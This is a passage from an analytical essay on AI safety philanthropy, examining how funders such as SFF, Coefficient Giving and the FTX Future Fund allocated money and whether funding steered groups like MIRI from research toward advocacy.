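Even by the higher figure, advocacy received well under half of the funding. That share is still larger than one would expect if charity law kept donors away from advocacy, and Tallinn is open about wanting some of it. His published priorities include liability laws for AI, speed limits on its development and off-switches. However, SFF accounted for only about 6 per cent of the 2025 total, and no comparable breakdown exists for Coefficient, so these percentages can't be generalised to the whole field.

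All 88 grants were for general support of an organisation or a named programme within it, so funders were less likely to steer the work directly after making a grant. They could still influence priorities by choosing whom to fund, and the amounts depended heavily on who was judging. SFF divided its twelve evaluators into a main panel of six and two specialised panels of three, called Freedom and Fairness. MIRI got $1.6 million, with 97 per cent from the Freedom panel and only $46,000 from the main panel. The Centre for the Governance of AI got nothing from the main panel and $7,000 from the Freedom panel, but $318,000 from the Fairness panel and $431,000 from a calculation that averaged all the evaluators' views.

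Recusals may explain part of MIRI's result, since two of the six main evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI and may have had to stand aside when the panel considered it. But the Freedom panel as a whole recommended $14.0 million, when SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. With three different people on that panel, the list of recipients would probably have been quite different, even with the same proposals.

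SFF also used its money to influence other donors. Of the $34.33 million, $9.7 million was in pledges that recipients could claim only if they raised money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted this condition got a boost in the evaluation. SFF said it wanted applicants to depend less on its own process, but the condition also favours groups that already know other donors or are good at raising money.

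### From evaluations to very large research grants

The best-known claim about the largest funder's spending comes from an analysis of the grants database of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient. It found that 68 per cent of the $28 million awarded for technical safety research in 2024, about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. The other $9 million went to all other technical safety research, including work on how to make models safe.

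Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said it had funded so little technical work overall because it had too few grantmakers and found it hard to hire more. He said it also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start when it looked for opportunities it was missing. With so little money going out, a handful of grants could shift the percentages a great deal, so they don't reliably show which research Open Philanthropy thought was worth doing.

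Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research invited work on attacks against AI models, sophisticated misbehaviour by language models, making models' inner workings easier to understand, and more theoretical approaches. Open Philanthropy said it wanted methods for AI agents of nearly human ability and methods that might still work on far more capable systems. With a public list like this, a funder can both select projects and steer what researchers propose.

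By 2026 the sums had changed beyond recognition. Coefficient named four large grants in its September post:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, for alignment research
- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research
- $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

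The four grants total at least $308 million, nearly a third of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI that year and about nine times SFF's whole 2025 round. All four fund research or bring researchers into the field. Coefficient approved Tsimerman's funding twelve days after their first conversation.

Small early grants can influence where larger grants later go. In August 2023, four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. SFF recommended another $276,000 for it in 2025, and it later merged with Resolution. Coefficient accounts for nearly all of the dollars, but the people who chose Timaeus in 2023 helped determine which researchers were available to fund in 2026.

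### Research against advocacy across the field

No funder publishes a total for advocacy. Manifund's grant database, Trace, lets users sort grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the labels and that they may be wrong. A general support grant is hard to classify by cause if the recipient does both advocacy and other work.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for about a decade, rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on groups that urged elite institutions to take AI risk seriously. The funding also produced a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. Paying online video makers to reach the general public was a new strategy. By this account, the older funding supported a kind of advocacy aimed at a few thousand influential people, though a grant database would list it as research,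 fellowships and conferences.

Stephen McAleese, who compiled the *Overview*, estimated in 2025 that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and governance. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100. The faster growth in non-technical staff is better evidence of a change in priorities than anything in the grant totals, because organisations spend most of their money on people. However, "non-technical" includes academic studies of regulation as well as lobbying, and some of the growth could come from McAleese finding groups that the earlier count had missed.

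Funding per person also shows how fast the money has grown. The $566 million for 2025 comes to about $515,000 for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's count. For the same staff, the 2026 figure would come to about $1.7 million each. They will not spend that much in a year. Part of the money covers later years, some of it buys computing power, and the field has hired since the count. BlueDot, for example, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months, and Epoch AI plans to roughly triple its capacity. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says much of the new money may take years to spend because so few people are available to give it out. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient.

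If the largest grants of 2026 are a guide, this new money may shift staff back towards technical research. It is too early to tell, because nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count since those grants were made.

### Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion

Critics of the field tend to quote a much larger number. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media, has spent years mapping the organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI and their donors. Fortune (2025) reported a total of more than $1 billion, which Weiss-Blatt linked to a small group of donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion.

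These running totals add up gifts from many years, so they are comparable to other running totals but not to a single year's spending. The October figure is about five times what Manifund's table shows for 2025. *Announcing Trace* reports a similar total: Trace listed $2.8 billion in grants, going back to 2003, when Manifund launched it in August 2026. By November it listed $3.5 billion. That $700 million rise in under three months can't all be new giving, since compilers also keep finding older grants.

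A single entry can greatly change a funding total. Two summaries had put the total at $500 million and $883 million. In a post on X, preserved on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt pointed out that both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and that the true sums were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute had received that money in 2021 as a single gift of cryptocurrency, which the *Overview* left off its chart of yearly funding.

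The gift belongs in a total of the wealth donors have put behind the cause, but including it would badly mislead anyone who wants to know what the field spends, because the institute can hold the money for years and gave only $7.1 million in grants in 2025. If the October total includes the gift, the gift makes up 23 per cent of it. A running total can also count the same dollar twice when one charity passes money to another, once when the first charity receives it and again when that charity makes a grant.

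The Bull Moose Project, a political group, reported a still larger figure of $5.9 billion already spent by a network of donors centred on Coefficient, and the *New York Post* repeated it. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the newspaper's account deceptive. Coefficient has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, by TNW's figures, and much of that went to global health. The $5.9 billion therefore seems unlikely to be money for AI safety alone.

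### Refusals, private gifts and motives

Published grant records list only the proposals that were funded. A few small funders also report how many were not. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026, and a fund for research on corrigibility, or keeping AI systems open to correction, supported eight of more than 100. The largest funders publish no such numbers. Coefficient says it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, but it doesn't list them, so outsiders can't check whether it rejects advocacy more often than research.

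A full list of refusals would still be an incomplete record of how funders select grantees. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own enquiries and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, so an organisation that neither of them approaches has not been refused by either. SFF has a preliminary stage in which about 40 people can approve small early grants. In past rounds, more than 95 per cent of the applications that its evaluators went on to judge had received one of these grants, so most of the selection happens before the stage that SFF describes in detail.

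Grant records probably understate funding for advocacy more than for research, because a 501(c)(4) can keep its donors' names private. Individual grants account for only 9 per cent of Trace's estimates for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which exists to move money quickly. Lightcone Commons at first listed two anonymous donors, who had promised at least $5 million between them, but later removed them from its site. Election spending is recorded in a separate public register. By 6 November 2026, AI safety and AI populist committees had spent $44.4 million, according to Gage, more than SFF recommended in all of 2025.

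Database entries don't explain a funder's motives beyond a stated purpose such as "general support". The September post from Coefficient Giving is more informative. Its grantmakers encouraged existing grantees to think about how they could spend more, for instance on computing power and higher salaries, and the post names Redwood and Epoch AI as two groups they prompted to bring them bigger plans. This is direct evidence that a funder changed the scale of what organisations proposed. Determining whether it also changed the subject of their research would require seeing the plans that Redwood and Epoch AI had drawn up before those conversations.

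## What happened when funders changed course

Sudden changes by funders are better evidence than grant lists of whether funding shapes priorities, because they show what organisations do after their funding changes. A group that loses a grant and closes a project may simply be unable to pay for it. If it takes up other work that suits its next funder, funding is more likely to have shaped its priorities. However, other things usually change in the same year, so the effect of funding is hard to isolate.

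### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. By the end of June 2022, it had committed about $132 million to 262 grants and investments in AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. It worked partly through more than a hundred "regrantors", people outside the fund who could each recommend grants from their own budget. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

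Groups waiting for a promised grant lost income they had planned to spend. Those that had already received money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's new managers can sue to recover gifts for its creditors. In 2023, FTX's new managers went to court to get records of $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety.

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023, six months after FTX collapsed. The loss of FTX's support is a poor explanation for this public appeal, because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave the Center about $5 million for general support in the month FTX failed. The attention that followed ChatGPT's release is a more likely cause.

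Open Philanthropy invited other former FTX grantees to apply for funding, but it also paused most new funding commitments for work on long-term risks and raised its standards. Much of its money came from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had lost about two-thirds of their value that year. Groups that had never received FTX money therefore also found funding scarcer, so comparing them with FTX's grantees doesn't isolate the effect of losing FTX's support.

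The FTX fraud also changed what some people believed. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023. Its leaders said they had come to doubt whether the community that used the offices was doing good, partly because of FTX. Attributing the closure only to lost grants would overlook this change in their views.

The only hint that funding steered people's behaviour dates from before FTX's collapse. *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026) mentions reports that groups of friends had begun to "perform" for regrantors. The fund had kept regrantors' names private to avoid distorting people's behaviour. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, replied to Young that he respected the reasons for the secrecy but doubted it had worked. These reports are four-year-old hearsay, and they don't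 identify any group that changed its plans.

Another crash might be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026, Chen asked people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent shared an estimate of 10 per cent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that grants might matter much less after such a crash, presumably because it would mean that AI was advancing more slowly. If so, funding would shrink at the same time as the evidence of danger weakened, and a group that then changed its work could be responding to either.

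### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, including the possible moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and the community around LessWrong. It still had plenty of money, so this case shows the effect of a funder's preferences more clearly than FTX does. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, reported that Open Philanthropy could also no longer use Good Ventures' money to fund many right-leaning think tanks.

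Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on fewer causes and have Open Philanthropy find other donors for the rest. Dustin Moskovitz added that reputation was only part of the problem, because defending unpopular grants also took time and energy. He declined to list the individual decisions because, he said, more detail would give critics more to attack. As a result, outsiders can't count the think tanks that lost money or tell whether politics was the reason in each case.

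Habryka objected that work on AI risk could get money only if it suited the donors' image. Lightcone makes a more general version of this complaint on the website of Lightcone Commons, the grantmaking platform it launched in 2026, saying that funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations" of the groups they support because they care more about publicity than results.

Lightcone responded to the loss by asking the public for donations in November 2024, and did not change its work to win Good Ventures back. Two years later it still runs LessWrong and its conference venue, Lighthaven, and it has added the grantmaking platform. Moskovitz even offered money for the platform's first round. But Lightcone could ask thousands of loyal readers for help. A conservative think tank whose readers came for its work on tax or defence would have found it much harder to raise money for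 an AI programme, and could have dropped the programme without closing.

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress five months after the announcement, which made conservative contacts more valuable to every other donor who cared about AI policy. SFF's 2025 grantees included the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Some donors also plan around Good Ventures' refusals. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of SFF's 2026 evaluators, explains that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund. A group can therefore lose the field's largest donor and continue its work unchanged with money from other donors.

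Good Ventures acted by selection, changing which recipients it considered acceptable. No published record shows a recipient changing its politics or its subject to become acceptable again. Such changes may have gone unreported, because the groups most likely to have made them have the least reason to admit it.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, many to individuals who wanted to try a research project or change careers. EA Funds closed it in August 2026 after nine years. According to Manifund, the outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy. Charities have to take extra legal care with all three kinds of grant, so the friction does not necessarily mean that anyone at EA Funds disapproved of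 policy work.

The closure followed a sharp fall in the fund's grantmaking. The fund had given $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, in 100 to 200 grants, but its database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. Most of the people who would have depended on the fund had lost their chance of a grant before the announcement.

Those with pending applications did fairly well. About $2.8 million of the fund's last $3.7 million was for existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which imported their applications automatically. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has one full-time employee and supports technical research and AI governance. By 1 November it had not published any grants.

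Other sources of small grants were growing quickly. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by the same date, almost all of them in 2026, and in September it took over Coefficient's programme for people moving into the field. A young researcher probably had a better chance of a small grant in late 2026 than two years earlier. But the source of the money had changed. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted donations from anyone, whereas Coefficient supplied more than a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

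The closure shows how an institution's rules can determine which projects get funded even when its own grantmakers would choose differently. Several of the former managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and another small fund. If they approve policy projects there that they could not approve before, the rules were the obstacle; otherwise, the rules mattered less than they thought.

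### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), which opened on 9 September, invites people to found new organisations, whereas most calls for proposals invite existing groups to suggest projects. It lists the initiatives that Coefficient wants to exist, and its opening page says there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

The money comes in stages named after those of venture capital. According to Manifund, a new group can get $200,000 to $2 million at "pre-seed", $2 million to $20 million at "seed", and $20 million to more than $200 million to "scale". The smallest grant in the last stage is more than the Long-Term Future Fund used to give away in three years. There is no deadline for submissions, and Coefficient automatically rejects any that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be written by AI.

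Some founders will already have wanted to do the work on the list, and Coefficient only selects them. But an engineer with no plan may also read the list and pick the item with the best prospects. The definition of steering doesn't quite fit the resulting organisation, because its only priorities have always been the funder's and it had none of its own to give up.

Francis expected movement capture mostly in young organisations, and here the funder's agenda predates the organisation. The agenda may still be right, since a grantmaker who sees hundreds of proposals may notice gaps that individual researchers miss. But the spread of work across new groups will be poor evidence of what people in the field independently think is important.

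Because the list is public and dated, researchers will later be able to separate the two kinds of founder by looking for traces of the idea in what each wrote before September 2026. They should be more careful about counting new groups. Five days before the launch, TNW reported that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on AI companies going public, and Anthropic has since done so. If many organisations appear in 2027, donors' growing wealth could explain how many there are, and Project Tailwind might explain only what they work on.

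### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

SFF's 2026 round is the most revealing of these cases, but it makes sense only with some knowledge of the method. The "S" stands for simulation. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits the method to five people, including Jaan Tallinn, Habryka and Andrew Critch, who sits on SFF's board. It works like this:

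1. The funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders.
2. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero at the amount beyond which more money would do no good.
3. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue in meetings and revise their curves.
4. Each funder draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator, to express how much they value letting that person direct the next dollar.
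5. Software hands out the money in small steps. At each step, the funder's curves determine which evaluator gets the money, and that evaluator's curves determine which applicant receives it. The software then moves everyone along their curves and repeats the step.
6. The funders look at the result and can change it.

Suppose one funder has $600,000, and the software distributes it $100,000 at a time. Two evaluators, Ada and Ben, judge a research lab, a policy institute and a protest group. The table shows how much each evaluator values the first, second, third and fourth $100,000 that an applicant receives, whoever directs it there.

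| Applicant | Ada's values | Ben's values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research lab | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| Policy institute | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| Protest group | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5, 3 |

The funder trusts the two about equally, valuing Ada's successive choices at 10, 8, 6 and 4 and Ben's at 9, 7, 5 and 3. The software therefore alternates between them:

- Ada gives the first $100,000 to the lab (10).
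- Ben gives the second to the protest group (9).
- Ada gives the third to the lab again (8, against 7 for the institute).
- Ben gives the fourth to the protest group (7, against 6 for the institute).
- Ada gives the fifth to the institute (7, against 6 for more money to the lab).
- Ben gives the last to the protest group (5, against 4 for more money to the institute).

The protest group ends up with the largest grant, $300,000, even though Ada thinks it is worthless. The lab gets $200,000 and the institute gets $100,000. If Ada had not just paid for the institute's first $100,000, Ben would have valued that money at 6 and chosen the institute for his last grant. An evaluator can therefore increase the funding of a group they dislike by paying for something another evaluator also wants.

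Now suppose the funder trusts Ben less and values Ben's choices at 5, 3 and 1. Ada then directs four of the six steps, the lab gets $300,000 and the protest group drops to $200,000. If the software instead used the average of Ada's and Ben's values, each applicant would get $200,000. The S-process therefore lets a funder shift money between kinds of work by changing how much it trusts each evaluator, even if the evaluators' opinions and the applicants' proposals stay the same.

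### SFF's 2026 round

When the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) opened the round in the spring, its application page named Tallinn as the only funder and listed his priorities for applicants to consider. Moskovitz had joined by the time SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Of the recommended money, Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million (46 per cent). According to Manifund, it was SFF's first round with more than one funder.

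| Source of the recommendations | Evaluators | SFF's estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 6 | $10m–$20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2m–$4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2m–$4m | $8.02m |
| Average of the evaluators' views | None | None | $10.40m |
| Total | 12 | $14m–$28m | $63.13m |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) often gives out more than it estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists an estimate and a total for eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024. Eight exceeded their estimates, some only slightly, and none fell below. The largest overshoot among them was in the first half of 2023, when SFF gave out $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. The 2026 total was more than twice the top of its estimated range, $28 million. Moskovitz's arrival accounts for most of the excess, though Tallinn's share alone would have exceeded the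 range.

A second funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), created a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track in 2024. It asks Freedom Track evaluators to look for work that prevents concentrations of authority and uses AI to strengthen human freedom. Half the money went through the Freedom Track, and SFF doesn't explain why. The track's three evaluators directed an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million each for the six on the Main Track.

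The most likely reason is that one or both funders valued the Freedom evaluators' choices much more than SFF had expected. The shape of the evaluators' curves may also have mattered. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an experienced evaluator whose curves at first fell to zero at $1.7 million for every applicant, implying that no group could use more than that well. An evaluator with such curves runs out of worthwhile grants sooner than one who thinks some groups could spend $5 million well.

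Applications closed on 22 April, before anyone outside SFF could have known that the Freedom Track would direct $31 million or that Moskovitz's money would be available, so applicants could not have tailored their proposals to either. As far as these two surprises are concerned, the distribution of the 2026 money across groups therefore reflects almost entirely how funders chose among proposals, rather than how applicants adapted to the money. Applicants could have tailored their proposals to Tallinn's priorities, which they could read before they applied.

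### Grants that SFF's evaluators recommended and nobody paid

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the S-process, can decline to handle a grant. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted on 9 September that in the 2026 round SFC had not handled some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. He also admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". Manifund quotes his statement but does not list the applications.

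SFC also said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Few funders would object to the first rule, but the second depends heavily on who applies it, because a television advert about extinction or a protest outside a laboratory can seem inflammatory to some people and overdue to others. A technical paper on interpretability does not carry that risk, so the second rule affects advocacy much more than research.

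SFC asked other organisations for advice on difficult cases. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC invited groups that it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. Nine accepted, and four of them agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked panel members to give a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants, or to abstain.

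Early messages to the evaluators choosing grants said that the panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. SFC has since corrected this. Panel members only give advice: they can't decide any grant, and they are not officially part of the S-process. Ashkie took responsibility for the mistake, which SFC attributes to internal confusion. Some evaluators may have spent part of the round believing that nine outside groups could block their choices.

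Even if members only give advice, they are judging organisations that may compete with them for money. At least two of the four named members, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF grants in 2025. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions on a grant were positive and how many were negative, but keeps each organisation's answers confidential so that members can speak freely. SFC staff and the funders can still see those answers. A member that hopes for a grant next year is therefore giving opinions of other groups that its potential funders can read. This could let funders influence what members say, though there is no evidence that any member has changed an opinion for this reason.

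SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more "chaos", because it thinks more grants would then carry serious risks. If that forecast is right, SFC will scrutinise advocacy more when public attention to AI is highest.

The last reversal came on 3 October, when SFF withdrew its funding recommendation for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, three days after announcing it. SFF had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received an early grant, but the funders did not pay the rest of the money. SFF gave no scientific reason for the decision. The withdrawal gives other grantees some reason to be more careful about what they post online, though it may not have changed their behaviour.

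### The evaluators' complaints and SFF's reply

*SFF is very suboptimal* appeared before the funders had settled the grants. Its author, a member of the Main Track panel, had been told to expect 30 hours of work, but the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour and score each from 0 to 4, which left about 20 seconds per application. The author finished the round without reading any application in full and believes that colleagues often relied on AI summaries.

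Other complaints bear more directly on who gets money. Most evaluators were new to the job and had little of the information about organisations that professional grantmakers collect. Some drew curves that did not express their views, and several probably left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults. Nobody followed an applicant from one year to the next. If these criticisms are right, some of the variation in SFF's grants reflects clumsy software and hurried reading, and an unexpected grant is not always evidence of a funder's strategy.

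The post also mentions confusing new eligibility rules, some of which aimed to stop SFF from funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. According to the post, the rules wasted evaluators' time, left groups uncertain and might cause SFF to miss good grants. A second evaluator from the same round endorsed the whole post, but was most concerned about an issue that SFF had suggested not writing about until it settled a policy in September. It is unclear whether that issue was the eligibility rules.

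SFC replied in the comments and corrected several details. Staff, not AI, had written the short names for proposals. Evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. One serious bug had affected three proposals for less than a day. SFC checked its records after the complaint about lost work and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. It defended the long application form as a way to discourage careless applicants, and pointed out that the Speculators had approved more than $8 million in quick grants in April and May. SFC did not defend or explain the advocacy rules.

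The author still thought SFF's decisions "moderately good" and its overall effect clearly positive, and hoped that its funders would switch to Habryka's forthcoming system if that proved better. That system, Lightcone Commons, uses a similar method with a shorter application. It also lets evaluators recommend groups that never applied, and pays evaluators 2 per cent of the money funders let them direct. The payment should attract better evaluators, but it also gives them a financial reason to hold views that rich donors like.

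### Steering, selection or lost money

| Case | What else changed | Best reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FTX collapse | ChatGPT, Meta's share price and trust in the community | Groups lost money; evidence of steering is hearsay |
| Good Ventures' withdrawals | Republicans won the 2024 elections | Selection |
| Long-Term Future Fund's closure | Other funds made many more small grants | Selection by the rules of an institution |
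| Project Tailwind | Donors were becoming richer | Too early to tell; founders may adopt the funder's agenda |
| SFF's 2026 totals | A second funder joined | Selection |
| SFC's refusals | Hostility to AI was growing | Selection, with pressure that could become steering |
| Wentworth's withdrawn grant | SFF learned of public statements | One researcher lost money |

Most of these cases show selection, and none shows well-documented steering, partly because selection is easier to see. Still, the two large withdrawals produced no prominent example of a group that visibly changed its subject to win the money back, which would be surprising if steering were common and crude. Lightcone continued its work and found other donors.

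SFF's next main round should be more informative than any of these, because applicants will know about SFC's rule on public discourse and the Freedom Track's $31 million before they start writing. If groups that planned confrontational campaigns in 2026 apply for quieter ones, or describe the same projects in the language of freedom, SFF will be able to compare their two sets of proposals and see how much they changed.

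## Three research organisations that turned to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) all did or funded research before they became known for advocacy. All three became much more visible in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, but their incomes followed very different paths. Comparing them therefore helps to separate the effect of money from the effect of attention. Funders' records can show that a group gained or lost money, but its reasons for changing its work are more likely to appear in its own plans and accounts.

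### MIRI loses hope in research

MIRI had changed direction several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003, Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem. It later spent some years building a community of people interested in extinction risks, then worked on mathematical theory, and in 2017 began a programme that relied more on engineering.

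In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that this last programme had "largely failed". MIRI began to cut back its alignment research at about that time, and a shortage of money can't explain the cuts. Open Philanthropy had given it about $7.7 million that year. A few months later, an anonymous investor gave it cryptocurrency that it sold for $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. The anonymous donor restricted only when MIRI could spend the money, allowing up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025.

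For the next two years, MIRI had plenty of money but little faith in its own research. It looked for better research plans, debated with other researchers and shrank, but it did not become an advocacy group. By the end of 2022 it had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets, according to Roko, a forum user who looked up its tax filing.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. It gave two reasons. It thought alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built an AI that could cause human extinction. It had also become more hopeful about governments, because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Its evidence included the response to Yudkowsky's *Time* article, which was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and a Senate forum at which Chuck Schumer, then the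 majority leader, asked attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. MIRI still considered its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

These two reasons arose about two years apart, which makes their effects unusually easy to distinguish. Pessimism about research was enough to make MIRI do less of it, but MIRI took up advocacy only after the public began to pay attention. The distinction isn't perfect, because GPT-4 also came out in 2023 and made some of MIRI's staff more pessimistic, and Malo Bourgon became chief executive that October. But Yudkowsky and Soares remained MIRI's leading voices after he took over.

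Attention affected MIRI's goals as well as its timing. Until shortly before MIRI turned to advocacy, its leaders had put more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to halt AI development. They did not have a treaty ready before a policy window opened, contrary to what Kingdon's theory would predict. MIRI published its draft treaty in 2025.

The January announcement included a dissent from one staff member, who argued that MIRI was still best at research and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The staff member disagreed about which work would be effective and did not mention donors.

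### What MIRI's accounts add

MIRI had $19.7 million in net assets at the end of 2023, about three years of spending at its 2024 rate. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019. The figures below come from MIRI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on research | $3.25m | $1.76m |
| Spending on outreach | $1.76m | $3.80m |
| All spending, including administration | $6.48m | $7.66m |
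| Donations and grants received | $0.60m | $2.29m |
| Investment income | $1.42m | $1.79m |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $15.2m | $12.4m |

In 2024, donations and grants covered 9 per cent of MIRI's spending, and its investments earned more than twice as much as it received from donations and grants. A group in that position has little reason to change its work to please a funder. Most of the money MIRI was spending came from people who gave before it changed strategy. The last $5.6 million of the anonymous gift became available in 2025, just as MIRI needed to pay for publicity, although the donor had given the money when MIRI was known for research.

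MIRI's leaders chose to turn to advocacy in 2023, but research still took 65 per cent of its programme spending in 2024, before falling to 32 per cent in 2025. MIRI's staff explained that the organisation had spent much of 2024 hiring and setting up new teams. Comparing each year's budget only with that year's events would therefore miss the cause of the shift.

The research figures also understate the decline in alignment work, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research. Its Technical Governance Team studies questions such as how inspectors could check who is using advanced chips. According to MIRI (2025), only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research was left by December 2025. The communications team had about seven full-time staff by then. The auditors' notes still describe MIRI's method as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior", which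 would have been accurate ten years earlier.

### MIRI's book and the money that followed

MIRI's demands grew stronger as its audience grew. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) wrote that MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It mainly addressed policymakers, but also wanted to reach their advisers and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. Duleba expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce most AI laws to ineffective compromises. As a first step, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch" that would let them halt development later.

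In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI's spending on advertising rose from $250 in 2024 to about $350,000 in 2025. The book earned $378,000 in sales and royalties, far less than it cost to produce and promote, so income was probably not the motive. MIRI reported that some members of Congress had called the book a valuable influence on their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge whether that would lead to action.

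MIRI did not know whether its old donors would pay for the new work. In December 2025 it asked the public for $6 million and raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, plus $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 per cent of the money. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports two later gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

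MIRI chose advocacy in 2023, and the large gifts for it came in 2026. Jenkins and Eckert found the same order in the civil rights movement, where outside money followed mobilisation. Money still affected how much advocacy MIRI could do. Before the fundraiser, its leaders could not say whether they would hire one or two people for the communications team or many more, and they used the result in their planning. They expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and most of the rest for running costs.

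The older gifts still depended heavily on luck. Five of the twelve donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* as having given at least $500,000 made money in cryptocurrency. Without the 2021 cryptocurrency boom, MIRI would have had to ask donors for money while it was changing its strategy, and might have chosen differently.

Moskovitz's gift is also a test of whether donors moderate the groups they support. It makes up about 60 per cent of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised between December 2025 and early 2026. MIRI's demands had only hardened before the gift. If they soften as that money runs out, people will reasonably suspect the donor's influence.

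### FLI becomes rich by accident

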